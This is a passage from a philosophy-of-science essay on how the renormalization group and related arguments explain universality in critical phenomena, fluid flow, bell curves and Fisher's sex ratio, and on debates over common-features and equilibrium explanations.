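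Each step also shrinks the picture, which divides the correlation length by three. A fixed point doesn't change under this step, so its correlation length must equal a third of itself, which is possible only if it is zero or infinite. A fixed point with an infinite correlation length describes systems exactly at their critical point. The Hamiltonians that flow to it form its basin of attraction, and the systems they describe form a universality class.

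Near the fixed point, each step multiplies every small deviation from it by a constant factor, much as each round of averaging multiplied the cumulants. Physicists call a deviation *relevant* if its factor is above 1, so that it grows, and *irrelevant* if its factor is below 1, so that it fades. For the three-dimensional Ising model, with blocks three spins across, the accepted exponents imply that *t*, the distance from the critical temperature, grows by a factor of about 5.72 at every step. The slowest-fading irrelevant deviation shrinks to about 40 percent of its size at each step, so about 1 percent of it is left after five steps.

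One can also get β from these factors. At each step, the magnetization grows by a factor of about 1.77. Once the irrelevant deviations have faded, the magnets before and after a step obey the same law, so

M(5.72t) = 1.77 M(t).

A power law satisfies this equation if 5.72^β = 1.77, which gives β ≈ 0.326. The starting Hamiltonian doesn't appear in this calculation, so all the systems in the basin have the same exponent, whatever their atoms are like.

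### Whether the system has to be infinite

No real magnet has an infinite correlation length, so none reaches the fixed point. Batterman concludes that the explanation needs infinite systems, as an idealization, because physicists could not locate the fixed point without them. Wu replies that what matters is how systems behave in the neighborhood of the fixed point, where physicists calculate the exponents. Large finite systems pass through this neighborhood. Wu proves that, under certain conditions, sorting systems by whether they pass through it gives the same universality classes as sorting them by whether they reach the fixed point.

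The factors above support this reply. A magnet with a correlation length of 1,000 lattice spacings can go through six steps before that length falls to about one spacing. By then, the irrelevant deviation that shrinks most slowly is less than half a percent of its original size. Similarly, ten rounds were enough to bring the exponential distribution very close to a bell curve.

In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) grant for the sake of argument that nobody can explain universality without fixed points. They regard fixed points as mathematical tools for studying the flow, so a physicist can use them without believing that any magnet is infinite. Finding the fixed point may thus require infinite systems, but details fade in finite magnets too.

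### What the averaging leaves in place

Some properties do not change however many times spins are averaged into blocks. The blocks of a three-dimensional lattice form another three-dimensional lattice. If reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so does reversing every block. If each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane, the average of several spins is an arrow in the same plane. The dimension of the system and the symmetry of its order parameter therefore stay the same at every step.

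Franklin gives a test that shows how dimension affects the outcome. Near the critical point, one can write the energy in terms of φ, the order parameter averaged over small regions, as a sum of the powers φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on. Odd powers drop out if reversing φ must leave the energy unchanged. In *d* dimensions, the term with the *p*-th power is relevant if

p − d(p − 2)/2

is positive and irrelevant if it is negative. In three dimensions, this expression equals 2 for φ², 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and −1 for φ⁸, and it keeps falling for higher powers. (A more detailed calculation shows that φ⁶ is irrelevant too.) Two materials with different forces between their atoms will generally have different amounts of φ⁸ and φ¹⁰ in their energy, but this does not affect their exponents. In five dimensions, even φ⁴ is irrelevant. In two, the expression equals 2 for every power, so the test does not rule any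 of them out.

Besides dimension and symmetry, Saatsi and Reutlinger list the range of the interaction, because the exponents can change if one spin's influence on another falls off slowly enough with distance. They also point out that "dimension" here refers to how the parts of a system are connected. A block of magnetic material made of thin slabs, for example, counts as two-dimensional if spins in different slabs do not interact.

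One also cannot tell from a detail's size whether it is relevant. Franklin describes magnets whose spins can point in any direction in space, which have their own universality class. If the spins align slightly more easily along one axis, this difference is relevant however small it is at the start, because it grows with each averaging step. As such a magnet approaches the critical temperature, it at first behaves like magnets without this difference, but then *crosses over* to the behavior of the Ising model.

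### The exponents, and the case of helium

Before the renormalization group, physicists had a simpler approach called mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of a spin's neighbors with an average and ignores fluctuations. It gives β = 1/2 for every system, whatever its dimension. As Saatsi and Reutlinger emphasize, mean-field theory already predicted that different materials would share exponents. But the exponents depend on dimension, so the theory predicted more agreement than there is.

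The following table compares Kadanoff's 1971 values with current ones.

| System | β in 1971 | β now |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.315 | 0.326 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid and vapor | 0.35 | about 0.325 |
| Superfluid helium | 0.359 | 0.349 |

Wu gives a measured value close to 0.33 for water, which also fits the Ising model.

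Batterman uses the 1971 figures to put superfluid helium in the same universality class as the fluids and the three-dimensional Ising magnet, but physicists now put it in a separate class. Liquid helium begins to flow without friction when it cools below about 2.17 kelvin. Its order parameter, as Franklin notes, is a quantum amplitude. This is a complex number with a size and a phase, so it has two components, like an arrow in a plane, whereas an Ising spin or a difference in density has only one. Batterman himself holds that a universality class depends on dimension and on the symmetry of the order parameter, so by his own criterion helium does not belong with the Ising magnet.

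The calculated exponents, 0.349 for two components and 0.326 for one, are close but differ by much more than the uncertainty in either. The heat capacity, which varies as t^(−α), separates the two classes more clearly. For the Ising model α is about 0.11, so the heat capacity grows without limit at the critical temperature. For helium, an experiment aboard the Space Shuttle in 1992 measured α as about −0.013, so the heat capacity rises to a finite peak.

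Sorting the systems by their 1971 values of β would have wrongly grouped carbon dioxide and xenon with helium. Their value of 0.35 was much closer to helium's 0.359 than to the Ising model's 0.315, yet they belong with the Ising model. Systems can have nearly equal exponents because they flow to the same fixed point, or because they flow to different fixed points with similar exponents. A more precise measurement can therefore show that two systems are in different classes, but to show that they are in the same class, physicists also need an argument about the flow.

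A universality class is a property of a transition, so one substance can belong to more than one class. Helium has an ordinary critical point between liquid and vapor at about 5.2 kelvin, where it behaves like carbon dioxide and xenon.

### Bell curves that the theorem does not explain

Similar curves can also have different explanations. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) credits the central limit theorem with making bell curves so common, and gives examples such as women's heights, guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar and the rain that collects in a cup during each shower. (Rainfall is a poor example, since light showers far outnumber downpours.)

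Lyon, in *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?*, argues that many quantities of this kind do not meet the theorem's conditions. One example is the weight of loaves of bread, which a popular book explains as the result of many small errors. A 1,000-gram loaf needs about 625 grams of flour, 375 grams of water, and small amounts of salt, sugar and yeast. If the baker measures everything else precisely but judges the flour by eye, the error in the flour dominates the sum and the theorem does not apply.

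Suppose the flour is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 20 grams either way, while five other errors are typically about 2 grams each. The weights of the loaves will then have an excess kurtosis of about −0.9, closer to the −1.2 of a flat distribution than to the 0 of a bell curve. If the weights did follow a bell curve, it would be mainly because the baker's errors with the flour did, so one would have to explain those errors.

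Other quantities are not sums. The strength of a steel part depends on how much manganese and nickel it contains and how it was heated and machined. These factors are not strengths, so they cannot add up to a strength. Height is also hard to treat as a sum. Many genes affect it, but they regulate each other, so their contributions are not independent, and it may be impossible to say how many centimeters each one adds.

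Lyon also suggests that heights may follow a *log-normal* distribution, which arises when many factors multiply instead of adding. One reason given, that a bell curve assigns some probability to negative heights, is weak, because if men average 175 centimeters with a standard deviation of 7, a height of zero is 25 standard deviations below the average. But a log-normal distribution with this average and spread has a skewness of only about 0.12, which makes it hard to tell apart from a bell curve. A histogram of heights that looks like a bell curve is therefore little evidence of whether the underlying factors add or multiply.

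Lyon tentatively proposes instead that bell curves are common because they have the greatest *entropy*, roughly the most disorder, of all distributions with a given variance. A process that fixes the average and variance, and otherwise tends toward disorder, would then produce a bell curve however its factors combine. Lyon admits that it is unclear what entropy means for loaves or heights, or why it should increase. Lyon also accepts that the theorem probably explains why sample averages follow bell curves, because statisticians design samples to consist of independent and similar items.

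### Whether the calculations apply to real fluids

The block-spin method starts with a lattice of spins, which is a model of a magnet. Franklin calls this the *real-space* approach and argues that physicists who use it to explain universality are already assuming it. They calculate the exponents of the Ising model and then apply them to water, without applying the method to a model of water.

The approach does show that some differences between magnets are irrelevant. Kadanoff, for instance, imagined adding an interaction between next-nearest neighbors and gradually strengthening it until it matched the one between nearest neighbors. The exponents stay the same throughout. Franklin objects that nobody has given a similar argument for a gradual change from a magnet to a fluid.

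Physicists can treat a fluid as if it were a magnet by using a model called the *lattice gas*. They divide the container into cells, each of which can hold at most one molecule, and count an occupied cell as a spin pointing up and an empty cell as one pointing down. If molecules in neighboring cells attract each other, the energy has the same form as in the Ising model. Franklin objects that this is a crude picture of a fluid, whose molecules can do much more than be present or absent. Physicists often defend it by saying that a real fluid has the same exponents as the model, but that is the fact they are supposed to explain. They also don't use the renormalization group to get from the fluid to the magnet.

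Franklin prefers the *field-theoretic* approach, which starts from a formula called the Landau-Ginzburg-Wilson Hamiltonian. It gives the energy as a function of φ, with terms in φ² and φ⁴ and another for how sharply φ varies from place to place. Since φ can represent a density difference as well as a magnetization, the result that higher powers of φ are irrelevant applies to every system with the same kind of order parameter. Franklin admits that this explanation is incomplete too, because in most cases physicists do not know how to write down the extra terms that distinguish one real fluid from another.

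Batterman replies that the field-theoretic approach is the one that takes universality for granted. Its Hamiltonian describes regions that contain many atoms, so it leaves out most of the details that distinguish one material from another. Physicists include only even powers of φ because they have already assumed a certain symmetry. To justify this starting point, they would have to show that atomic details stop mattering as they move from the scale of atoms to the scale of these regions. Batterman thinks they can do this with real-space methods, at least in principle. He also calls it a myth that there are two kinds of explanation here.

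The history of the subject offers some support for this last claim. According to Jona-Lasinio, two early versions of the renormalization group looked so different that some physicists thought they were barely related, yet they gave exactly the same results. Methods can agree like this if a smooth change of variables turns one into the other, because such a change preserves the behavior around the fixed point. But Franklin and Batterman disagree about which calculation shows that real fluids and magnets must share the same exponents, not about the values of those exponents.

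Both criticisms seem correct. Real-space calculations can start from individual spins, but they cover only the systems that someone has modeled. Field-theoretic calculations cover a much wider range of systems but start above the scale of atoms. Together, the two kinds of calculation support the conclusion that if φ, with a certain dimension and symmetry, describes a system near its critical point, then the system's remaining details do not affect its exponents. Physicists have not shown, starting from its molecules, that water meets this condition. They believe it does because its order parameter is of the right kind and because experiments near the critical point, including measurements of β, agree with the theory.

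## Whether citing shared features is enough

An obvious way to explain why different systems behave alike is to name features they share. Water and xenon, for example, are both three-dimensional, and each has a one-component order parameter near its critical point. Philosophers disagree about whether naming such features explains why the systems behave alike.

An account that explains a shared behavior by citing properties the systems have in common is a *common-features explanation*. Batterman and Rice argue that such an account leaves out the most important part. It mostly restates the question, because one can still ask why these features matter and others do not, and why such different systems have them. Two replies defend common features: Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, and Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*

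### The lattice gas

Batterman and Rice's main example is the *lattice gas*, a computer model of a flowing fluid. It is a *minimal model*, a highly simplified one that reproduces the shared behavior but doesn't resemble any real member of the class in detail. Particles move on a hexagonal grid, in which every point has six neighbors. At each time step, a particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel. If particles meet at a point and their momenta add up to zero, they all turn by 60 degrees, so two particles that collide head-on leave along a different line of the grid. Otherwise, the particles keep moving in the same direction.

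No real fluid is made of particles like these. Water molecules move in all directions at a wide range of speeds and attract each other from a distance. But the density and momentum of the lattice particles, averaged over thousands of particles and many ticks, change in much the same way as those of a real fluid, which engineers describe with the Navier–Stokes equations.

Slow, steady flow between two walls is a good test. Friction holds the fluid still at the walls, so it moves fastest in the middle. Let *u* be the speed at a distance *y* from one wall, *H* the distance between the walls, *G* the push on each unit of volume and μ the viscosity, a measure of how strongly the fluid resists flowing. The Navier–Stokes equations then reduce to μu″ = −G, and since *u* is zero at both walls,

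u = (G/2μ) y(H − y).

This speed forms a parabola when plotted from wall to wall. Halfway between a wall and the middle, the fluid moves at three-quarters of its top speed. Olive oil flows much more slowly than water under the same push, but the fraction is three-quarters for both, because viscosity changes the top speed but not the shape of the curve. Kadanoff and two colleagues found the same parabola in the lattice gas in 1989.

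Batterman and Rice list three features that the lattice gas shares with real fluids:

- *Locality*: only a particle's immediate neighbors influence it.
- *Conservation*: the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same.
- *Symmetry*: the fluid behaves the same way in every direction.

Symmetry is a surprising item on this list, since a grid has preferred directions. An earlier lattice gas, from 1973, also had locality and conservation, but it used a square grid, and its large-scale flow depended on the current's angle to the grid. The momentum that a current carries forward depends partly on the sum, over the grid's directions, of the fourth power of the cosine of each direction's angle to the current. On a square grid, this sum is 2 for a current along a grid line and 1 for a current at 45 degrees to it. On a hexagonal grid, it is 2.25 at every angle.

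A hexagonal grid is therefore symmetric enough to produce realistic flow, although it looks the same only after turns of 60 degrees and so doesn't strictly have the symmetry of water. One has to do the calculation to find out which kind of symmetry the model and the fluid need to share.

### Three further questions

Batterman and Rice hold that anyone who cites locality, conservation and symmetry must still answer three questions. Why does the behavior require these features? Why do the other details, which vary from fluid to fluid, not affect the behavior? And why do such different fluids share these features?

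They think the renormalization group answers all three questions. Repeated averaging removes the irrelevant details, and the features still shared by all the systems that reach a given fixed point must be the ones that matter. In their view, working out which systems belong to the class also explains why these are the common features.

They make the same argument about an example from biology. In 1930, the biologist R. A. Fisher explained why about half of all offspring are male in many species. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will have more grandchildren than average. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce, and the same reasoning applies if females are scarce. The numbers of sons and daughters balance when they are equal, provided that a son and a daughter require the same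 resources from their parents on average. If a son required twice as much, there would be one son for every two daughters.

Batterman and Rice say that citing the equal cost is not enough, since one can ask why species with very different mating habits all share it. Rodriguez points out that nobody has applied the renormalization group, or comparable mathematics, to this case, so any answers to the three questions here must come from some other source.

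### Whether the model explains the fluid

The lattice gas and water belong to the same universality class. Lange's first objection is that if this lets the lattice gas explain how water flows, it should also let water explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists do not explain how a simple model behaves by citing the behavior of a messy real fluid. Lange concludes that Batterman and Rice cannot account for this asymmetry.

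McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken the explanandum. Batterman and Rice want to explain why a whole class of systems flows in the same way. The lattice gas is not their explanans and water is not their explanandum, so they don't have to say why one explains the other.

This reply works well for the class question, because the averaging argument treats water and the lattice gas alike, as two of the systems whose agreement needs explaining. But Batterman and Rice describe the models themselves as explanatory, whereas the reply commits McKenna to saying that a minimal model explains nothing in isolation, and even that there is no sense in which it explains a target system. Elsewhere in the same article, though, McKenna allows that scientists can use the model to explain a particular system once they know why the whole class behaves alike.

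The model may still be useful for calculation. An irrelevance demonstration can show that all members of a class have the same exponent without giving its value. Physicists can then find the value by studying whichever member is easiest to work with, which is why they prefer the Ising model to water. Someone who had measured xenon's exponent could just as well use it to predict the Ising model's. Lange is right that this prediction would not explain the Ising model's exponent. By the same reasoning, calculating the Ising model's exponent does not on its own explain water's.

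### Class membership as a shared feature

Lange also objects that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming a version of the view they reject. They say that different fluids flow alike because repeated averaging takes them all to the same fixed point. But being taken to that fixed point is itself a property that every member of the class has, so they seem to be citing a common feature after all.

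McKenna's answer relies on Batterman and Rice's distinction between the question of how accurate a model must be to explain and the question of what makes it explanatory. They define a common-features account as one that answers both questions at once, with the claim that a model explains because it is accurate about certain features of its target. But nobody can tell what the model has to get right from the fact that water and the lattice gas reach the same fixed point. McKenna concludes that someone can cite a common feature without giving a common-features account.

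This works only with that narrow definition. Lange could stop talking about the accuracy of models and still say that members of the class behave alike because of a shared property. The more important issue is whether the property explains anything.

The central limit theorem is a simpler case. The exponential distribution, the uniform distribution and the fair coin share two features, a finite variance and membership of the bell curve's basin of attraction. One can check whether a distribution has a finite variance without knowing anything about sums, but to say that it is in the basin is just to say that its sums approach a bell curve. Citing the basin to explain why they do would be like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. The calculation with cumulants explains the bell curve by deriving it from features that one can check in advance. Lange is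 right that membership of the class is a common feature, but someone has to derive it from other features before it explains anything.

### Whether an explanation must explain its premises

Finally, Lange objects to the demand for further answers. A symmetry can explain how fluids flow even if nobody has explained why fluids have that symmetry. The explanation may well make people curious about the symmetry, but that doesn't make the explanation incomplete.

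In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2016) independently reached a similar conclusion. Povich argues that nearly all explanations would fail if they could never cite anything that itself needed explaining, and that Batterman and Rice do not justify the point at which they stop asking for further explanation. Povich compares fluids to apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without investigating why color makes no difference to rolling or why apples and bowling balls are both round. The second question probably has no interesting answer.

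The example is persuasive partly because rolling is such an undemanding behavior. Suppose that the apple and the bowling ball also reach the bottom at the same time, and someone asks why. A ball that rolls without slipping down a slope at an angle θ accelerates at

g sin θ / (1 + k),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* depends on how far the ball's mass lies from its center. For a uniform solid ball, *k* is 2/5, and for a thin hollow one it is 2/3. On a two-meter slope at 10 degrees, a solid ball takes about 1.81 seconds and a hollow one about 1.98. Since both balls are spherical, citing their shape would not explain why the apple and the bowling ball arrive together. The derivation identifies the additional feature that matters, which is how the mass is distributed. It also shows that weight and size do not matter, because they cancel.

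Povich could accept all this. On Povich's account, an explanation must represent the features the behavior depends on, so that we can work out what would happen if they were different. The other features must in fact be irrelevant, and Povich even counts this irrelevance as part of what explains the rolling. The renormalization group is then a method for discovering which features matter, with no explanatory power of its own.

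Povich also doubts that the renormalization group can explain why details are irrelevant, rather than just show that they are. Similarly, the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this does not tell us why. The distinction is sound, but it counts against some demonstrations more than others. Testing fifty distributions on a computer shows that skewness fades as one adds more copies, while the calculation with cumulants also shows why. Povich concedes in a footnote that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas.

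The criticism is stronger when it comes to prevalence. Some liquids, called liquid crystals, consist of rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so these liquids do not behave the same way in every direction. The unmodified Navier–Stokes equations do not describe them accurately. Averaging can show that this symmetry matters, but to learn why water has it and liquid crystals lack it, we have to study their molecules. Similarly, Fisher's argument does not explain why sons and daughters take the same resources to raise in sheep and mule deer but not in bees.

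McKenna defends the demand for further answers because, without them, the resemblance between the lattice gas and a real fluid might be a mathematical coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to trust it. This is a good reason to want evidence that the fluid has the relevant features and that its other details are irrelevant, but we can have good evidence for both claims without being able to explain them. For example, an engineer can measure whether water flows the same way in every direction and rely on the result without knowing why.

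Batterman replies to Lange and Reutlinger in *Universality and RG Explanations*. Lange had cited the physicist Michael Fisher's remark that a good model, like a good caricature, emphasizes the most important features. Batterman agrees that this sounds like a common-features account, but asks why those features are the important ones. Kadanoff defined universality by saying that behavior near a critical point depends only on dimension and the symmetry of the order parameter. If this dependence needs explaining, citing dimension and symmetry alone cannot explain it.

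That argument is valid, but it changes the explanandum. Compare two facts:

- Water and xenon have the same critical exponent.
- A system's critical exponent depends on its dimension and the symmetry of its order parameter, and on nothing else.

Dimension and symmetry are already part of the second fact, so citing them cannot explain it. They aren't part of the first fact, so Lange and Reutlinger can cite them there without circularity, but they still need a derivation that connects these features to the exponent. Without one, citing dimension and symmetry explains no more than citing the fact that water and xenon both consist of molecules.

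Batterman's reply also doesn't answer Lange's question about prevalence, which was why an explanation must include why all members of the class have the common features. Batterman responds that one must show that these features are the important ones. A physicist could show this without knowing why any particular fluid has them.

### Gases and oscillators

Reutlinger argues that the renormalization group explains in a familiar way, and uses a comparison that the philosopher David Papineau had made with ordinary gases. At the same temperature, the molecules of any gas have the same mean kinetic energy *E*. If *N* molecules occupy a volume *V*, the pressure is

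p = (2/3)(N/V)E.

At room temperature, helium atoms typically travel at about 1,370 meters per second and nitrogen molecules at about 520. Nitrogen molecules are seven times heavier, so the two gases have the same mean kinetic energy. They exert the same pressure because pressure depends on mass and speed only through kinetic energy. Papineau explains the equal pressures by citing this common feature. Reutlinger thinks dimension and symmetry play the same role for fluids and magnets near their critical points.

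Batterman objected in 2000 that dimension and symmetry are not sufficient for the shared behavior. This is true, since a magnet far below its critical temperature has the same dimension and symmetry as one near that temperature but doesn't follow the power law. Reutlinger answers that a common feature only has to be an indispensable part of a larger explanation that is sufficient. Mean kinetic energy, for example, is not sufficient by itself either, because the explanation also needs the laws of mechanics and some statistical assumptions. For critical phenomena, Reutlinger includes the averaging steps and the flow in the larger explanation. Lange similarly concedes that an explanation may have to show how the common features lead to the behavior. So neither Reutlinger nor Lange defends the bare list of features that Batterman and Rice criticize.

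Rodriguez sympathizes with Batterman but thinks Reutlinger's comparison needs an answer. If the renormalization group explains the same way the theory of gases does, it is hard to see why physicists regard it as a new way of doing physics. Rodriguez therefore compares critical phenomena with two older cases.

One example is the *ideal gas*, an imaginary gas whose particles do not interact. Its quantum description includes the particles' mass and spin, which differ from gas to gas, but neither appears in the gas law when the gas is dilute enough. A gas is dilute enough when the volume over which a particle's quantum wave spreads is much smaller than the volume available to each particle. For helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the ratio of the first volume to the second is about three parts in a million. In liquid helium at 2.17 kelvin, it is more than 4. Helium-4 becomes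 superfluid at that temperature, while helium-3, whose atoms have a different spin, does not.

The other case is the *harmonic oscillator*, which describes pendulums, weights on springs, vibrating molecules and certain electric circuits. These have no material in common. What they share is a form of equation. Suppose that *x* measures how far such a system is from its resting state, and V(x) is its energy there. For small *x*, almost any smooth V has the form

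V(x) ≈ V(0) + ½V″(0)x²,

which makes the system oscillate at a frequency that does not depend on the size of the swing. A pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side takes about 0.2 percent longer per swing than one that barely moves, and at 60 degrees the difference is about 7 percent. The argument fails if V″(0) is zero. A weight held between two springs at their natural length, and then pulled slightly sideways, is such a case. If friction and gravity are negligible, halving the size of its swing doubles the time it takes.

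According to Rodriguez, the explanation of critical phenomena combines the two. Like the theory of gases, it starts with a crude picture of what the systems consist of, in this case the Ising model of a magnet. But its conclusion, like that of the oscillator, also covers quite different kinds of systems. This conclusion justifies starting from such a crude picture, because it shows that a more realistic one would have led to the same exponents. Rodriguez calls this an "explicative loop".

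The loop is a real difference in how physicists find out which features matter.

But in all three cases, the answer to the class question is a derivation from shared features in which the differences between systems drop out or become negligible. Rodriguez's loop also depends on the step from magnets to fluids, and Franklin finds the real-space argument incomplete at that step.

### Four parts of an answer

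Much of the dispute arises because people use "citing common features" to mean different things: naming a feature that the systems share, proving that it is sufficient for the behavior, proving that the differences between the systems are irrelevant, or explaining why the systems share the feature. The participants disagree about which of these an explanation must include.

| | Lange and Reutlinger | Povich | Batterman and Rice |
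|---|---|---|---|
| Name a shared feature | Required | Required | Required, but not enough |
| Prove it sufficient | Required, together with general laws | The behavior must really depend on the feature | Required, and they also ask why it is necessary |
| Prove the other differences irrelevant | Not a separate requirement | They must be irrelevant, but nobody has to explain why | Required |
| Explain why the systems share it | Not required | Not required | Required |

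Naming a feature is useful only if the systems have it, which can be hard to establish. It is easy to check that two balls are round, but no one has yet derived that water near its critical point has the feature cited to explain its behavior.

If a shared feature is proved sufficient for a behavior, there is often no need to prove separately that the systems' other features are irrelevant. A proof that uses only the shared feature and general laws, like the derivation for rolling balls, applies to every system with that feature, whatever its other details. But one could also prove sufficiency by working through the systems one at a time, using all the details of each, as Fisher's imagined computer would. This would show that the differences do not matter, but it would not explain why. Explaining why the class shares the behavior therefore requires a proof that does not rely on the details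 that distinguish the systems.

A shared feature can help explain why a class of systems behaves alike even if the feature is not necessary for the behavior. Being spherical helps explain why apples and bowling balls both roll down slopes, although cans roll too. However, finding where a class ends requires asking which systems would behave differently without the feature, which is why liquid crystals and square grids are informative.

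The two sides are closer than they appear if what needs explaining is why a given range of systems behave alike. Both require an explanation to cite shared features and derive the common behavior from them. Batterman and Rice are right that the explanation must also account for the irrelevance of the systems' other details, but the origin of the shared features is usually a further question, as Lange and Povich rightly say.

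The question of whether citing a shared feature is enough becomes pressing when the feature is almost the same thing as the behavior. The steel strut and the much shorter wooden one buckle at the same load because they have the same value of EI/L². This explanation is correct, and Euler's derivation proves that having the same value is sufficient for buckling at the same load. But the buckling load is that value multiplied by π², so anyone puzzled by the match will want to know why two such different struts have the same EI/L².

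## What an answer about the class says about one member

Water, olive oil and many other fluids flow through a pipe with the same parabolic profile, fastest in the middle and still at the walls. According to Batterman and Rice, explaining why these fluids share the profile also explains why the water in one particular pipe has it. They hold that both facts have the same explanation, namely an account of why the differences between the fluids do not matter.

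That is true of only some classes. It depends on whether something makes each member behave as it does, or whether the members that would have behaved differently are missing from the class.

### What has to be true of the one pipe

Take water in a round pipe two centimeters wide. At an average speed of 5 centimeters per second, it flows smoothly and its profile is a parabola. At 50 centimeters per second the flow is turbulent, and the profile is much flatter in the middle. Even at the lower speed, the parabola needs about a meter of pipe to develop after the inlet. The answer to the class question is therefore conditional, and an explanation of this water's profile needs a second premise:

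- Any fluid that meets conditions C has a parabolic profile.
- The water in this pipe meets conditions C.

The conditions include a constant viscosity, a low enough speed and enough distance from the inlet. An irrelevance demonstration establishes the first premise, but someone has to examine the pipe to establish the second.

In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna says that scientists must explain the whole class before they can use a minimal model to explain one system. This requirement is reasonable for a model that looks nothing like its target, but it doesn't apply to explanation in general. An engineer can explain the profile in this pipe from the measured properties of water without mentioning any other fluid.

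### Equilibrium explanations

Some explanations apply to a single system even though they include almost nothing about its past. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been in an office at that temperature for hours.

Suppose the office is at 21 °C and the temperature difference between the coffee and the room halves every half hour. Coffee that starts at 85 °C is 64 degrees warmer than the room. After five hours the difference has halved ten times, to less than a tenth of a degree. Iced coffee that starts at 5 °C is also within a tenth of a degree of room temperature by then. The starting temperature still matters after only one hour, when coffee that started at 85 °C is at 37 °C and coffee that started at 65 °C is at 32 °C. The explanation therefore has to include a fact about this particular cup, that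 it has been there for hours.

An *equilibrium explanation* shows that a system would have reached its present state from any of a wide range of starting points. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) used as a main example R. A. Fisher's sex-ratio argument that parents gain by producing whichever sex is scarcer. Carl Düsing had put a simpler version into algebra in 1884, as Sober recounts in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if *m* males and *f* females together produce *N* offspring, the average male has N/m offspring and the average female has N/f.

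Let 1,000 animals produce 1,200 offspring, and compare a parent who had four sons with one who had four daughters:

| Males | Females | Offspring per male | Offspring per female | Grandchildren from four sons | Grandchildren from four daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 6 | 1.5 | 24 | 6 |
| 400 | 600 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 600 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
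| 800 | 200 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Selection therefore moves the population toward 500 of each, where no mix of sons and daughters does better than any other. The argument holds even if some animals have more than one mate. If 50 of the 500 males father all 1,200 offspring, they have 24 each and the other 450 have none, but the average per male is still 2.4.

A biologist who finds about as many males as females in a herd of deer can use this argument to explain the ratio without knowing whether the herd once had too many males or too many females. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* quotes Sober's conclusion that we may be "ignorant of the event's cause, but explanation is possible nonetheless". The same argument explains why many species have an even ratio, so here Batterman and Rice are right that one answer works for both questions.

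The herd still has to meet the argument's conditions. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* (Sober, 2000) lists two of them for Fisher's model: mating must be random, and parental pairs must differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. If every pair in the herd had the same inherited tendency to have two sons for every three daughters, selection could not change the ratio, and the herd would stay at 400 males to 600 females. The differences between pairs must also be heritable, raising a son must take as much of the parents' resources as raising a daughter, and enough generations must have passed.

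How much one needs to know about the herd's past depends on the kind of equilibrium. Sober illustrates this with a population that has two traits, A and B, each of which leads to more offspring when it is rare. Any mixture of the two moves toward the same proportions. Sober calls the states in which the population is all A or all B *absorbing states*, because selection cannot move a population out of them. An equilibrium is *global* if the system reaches it from every starting point except the absorbing states, and *local* if it does so only from some.

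Now suppose that each trait does better when it is common. A population whose share of As starts even slightly above a certain threshold ends up all A, and one that starts even slightly below it ends up all B. To explain why a particular population is all A, one has to say which side of the threshold it started on.

Sober says equilibrium explanations are not causal, because they do not identify the actual cause. Pendergraft replies that they still provide causal information, because they limit the kinds of causes that could have been at work. On either view, the explanation applies to this herd only if the herd satisfies those limits.

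### Keeping only what made a difference

Michael Strevens's "kairetic" account of explanation gives a more general reason to expect the two questions to share an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats it as one of three main causal accounts. To explain a single event, one starts with a full description of its causes, then removes each detail or makes it vaguer, as long as what is left is still enough to bring the event about. The remaining details are the ones that made a difference.

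This differs from asking whether the event would have happened without a given cause. Suppose a falling branch breaks a window a second before a large hailstone would have. The window would have broken without the branch, yet the branch broke it. Under the philosopher J. L. Mackie's theory, the branch is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the breakage, such as the branch's weight and speed and the thinness of the glass. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, credits Mackie's approach with preserving the idea that causes make a difference even when there is a backup.

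Strevens's procedure removes the sex ratio of thirty generations ago from the explanation of the deer, because almost any ratio would have led to the present one. It removes the arrangement of the crystals from the explanation of the collapsed steel strut and keeps the stiffness, length and cross-section. In both cases, the best explanation of the one system includes the same factors as the explanation of the class.

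Not everyone agrees that leaving out detail improves an explanation of one event. On an early version of Woodward's account, the best explanation answers the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that high-level explanations do not appear to be better by this standard. Someone who also knows the herd's starting ratio can say what the herd looked like ten generations ago, and what it would have looked like if it had started differently.

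An explanation can also leave out too much. Franklin-Hall describes a pigeon that pecks when it sees something red, but would also have pecked if tickled or offered food. The explanation "It pecked because it saw something red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food" covers more pecks but explains this one less well. We would learn little about any particular member from a class answer that joins different causes with "or".

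These objections concern which explanation is best, but the class answer only has to be *an* answer for the one herd. On Strevens's view, it qualifies only if the discarded details made no difference in this herd and the event being explained is no more specific than the behavior the class shares. "The herd is about half male" meets the second condition, but "the herd has 520 males and 480 females" does not.

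### A room full of good readers

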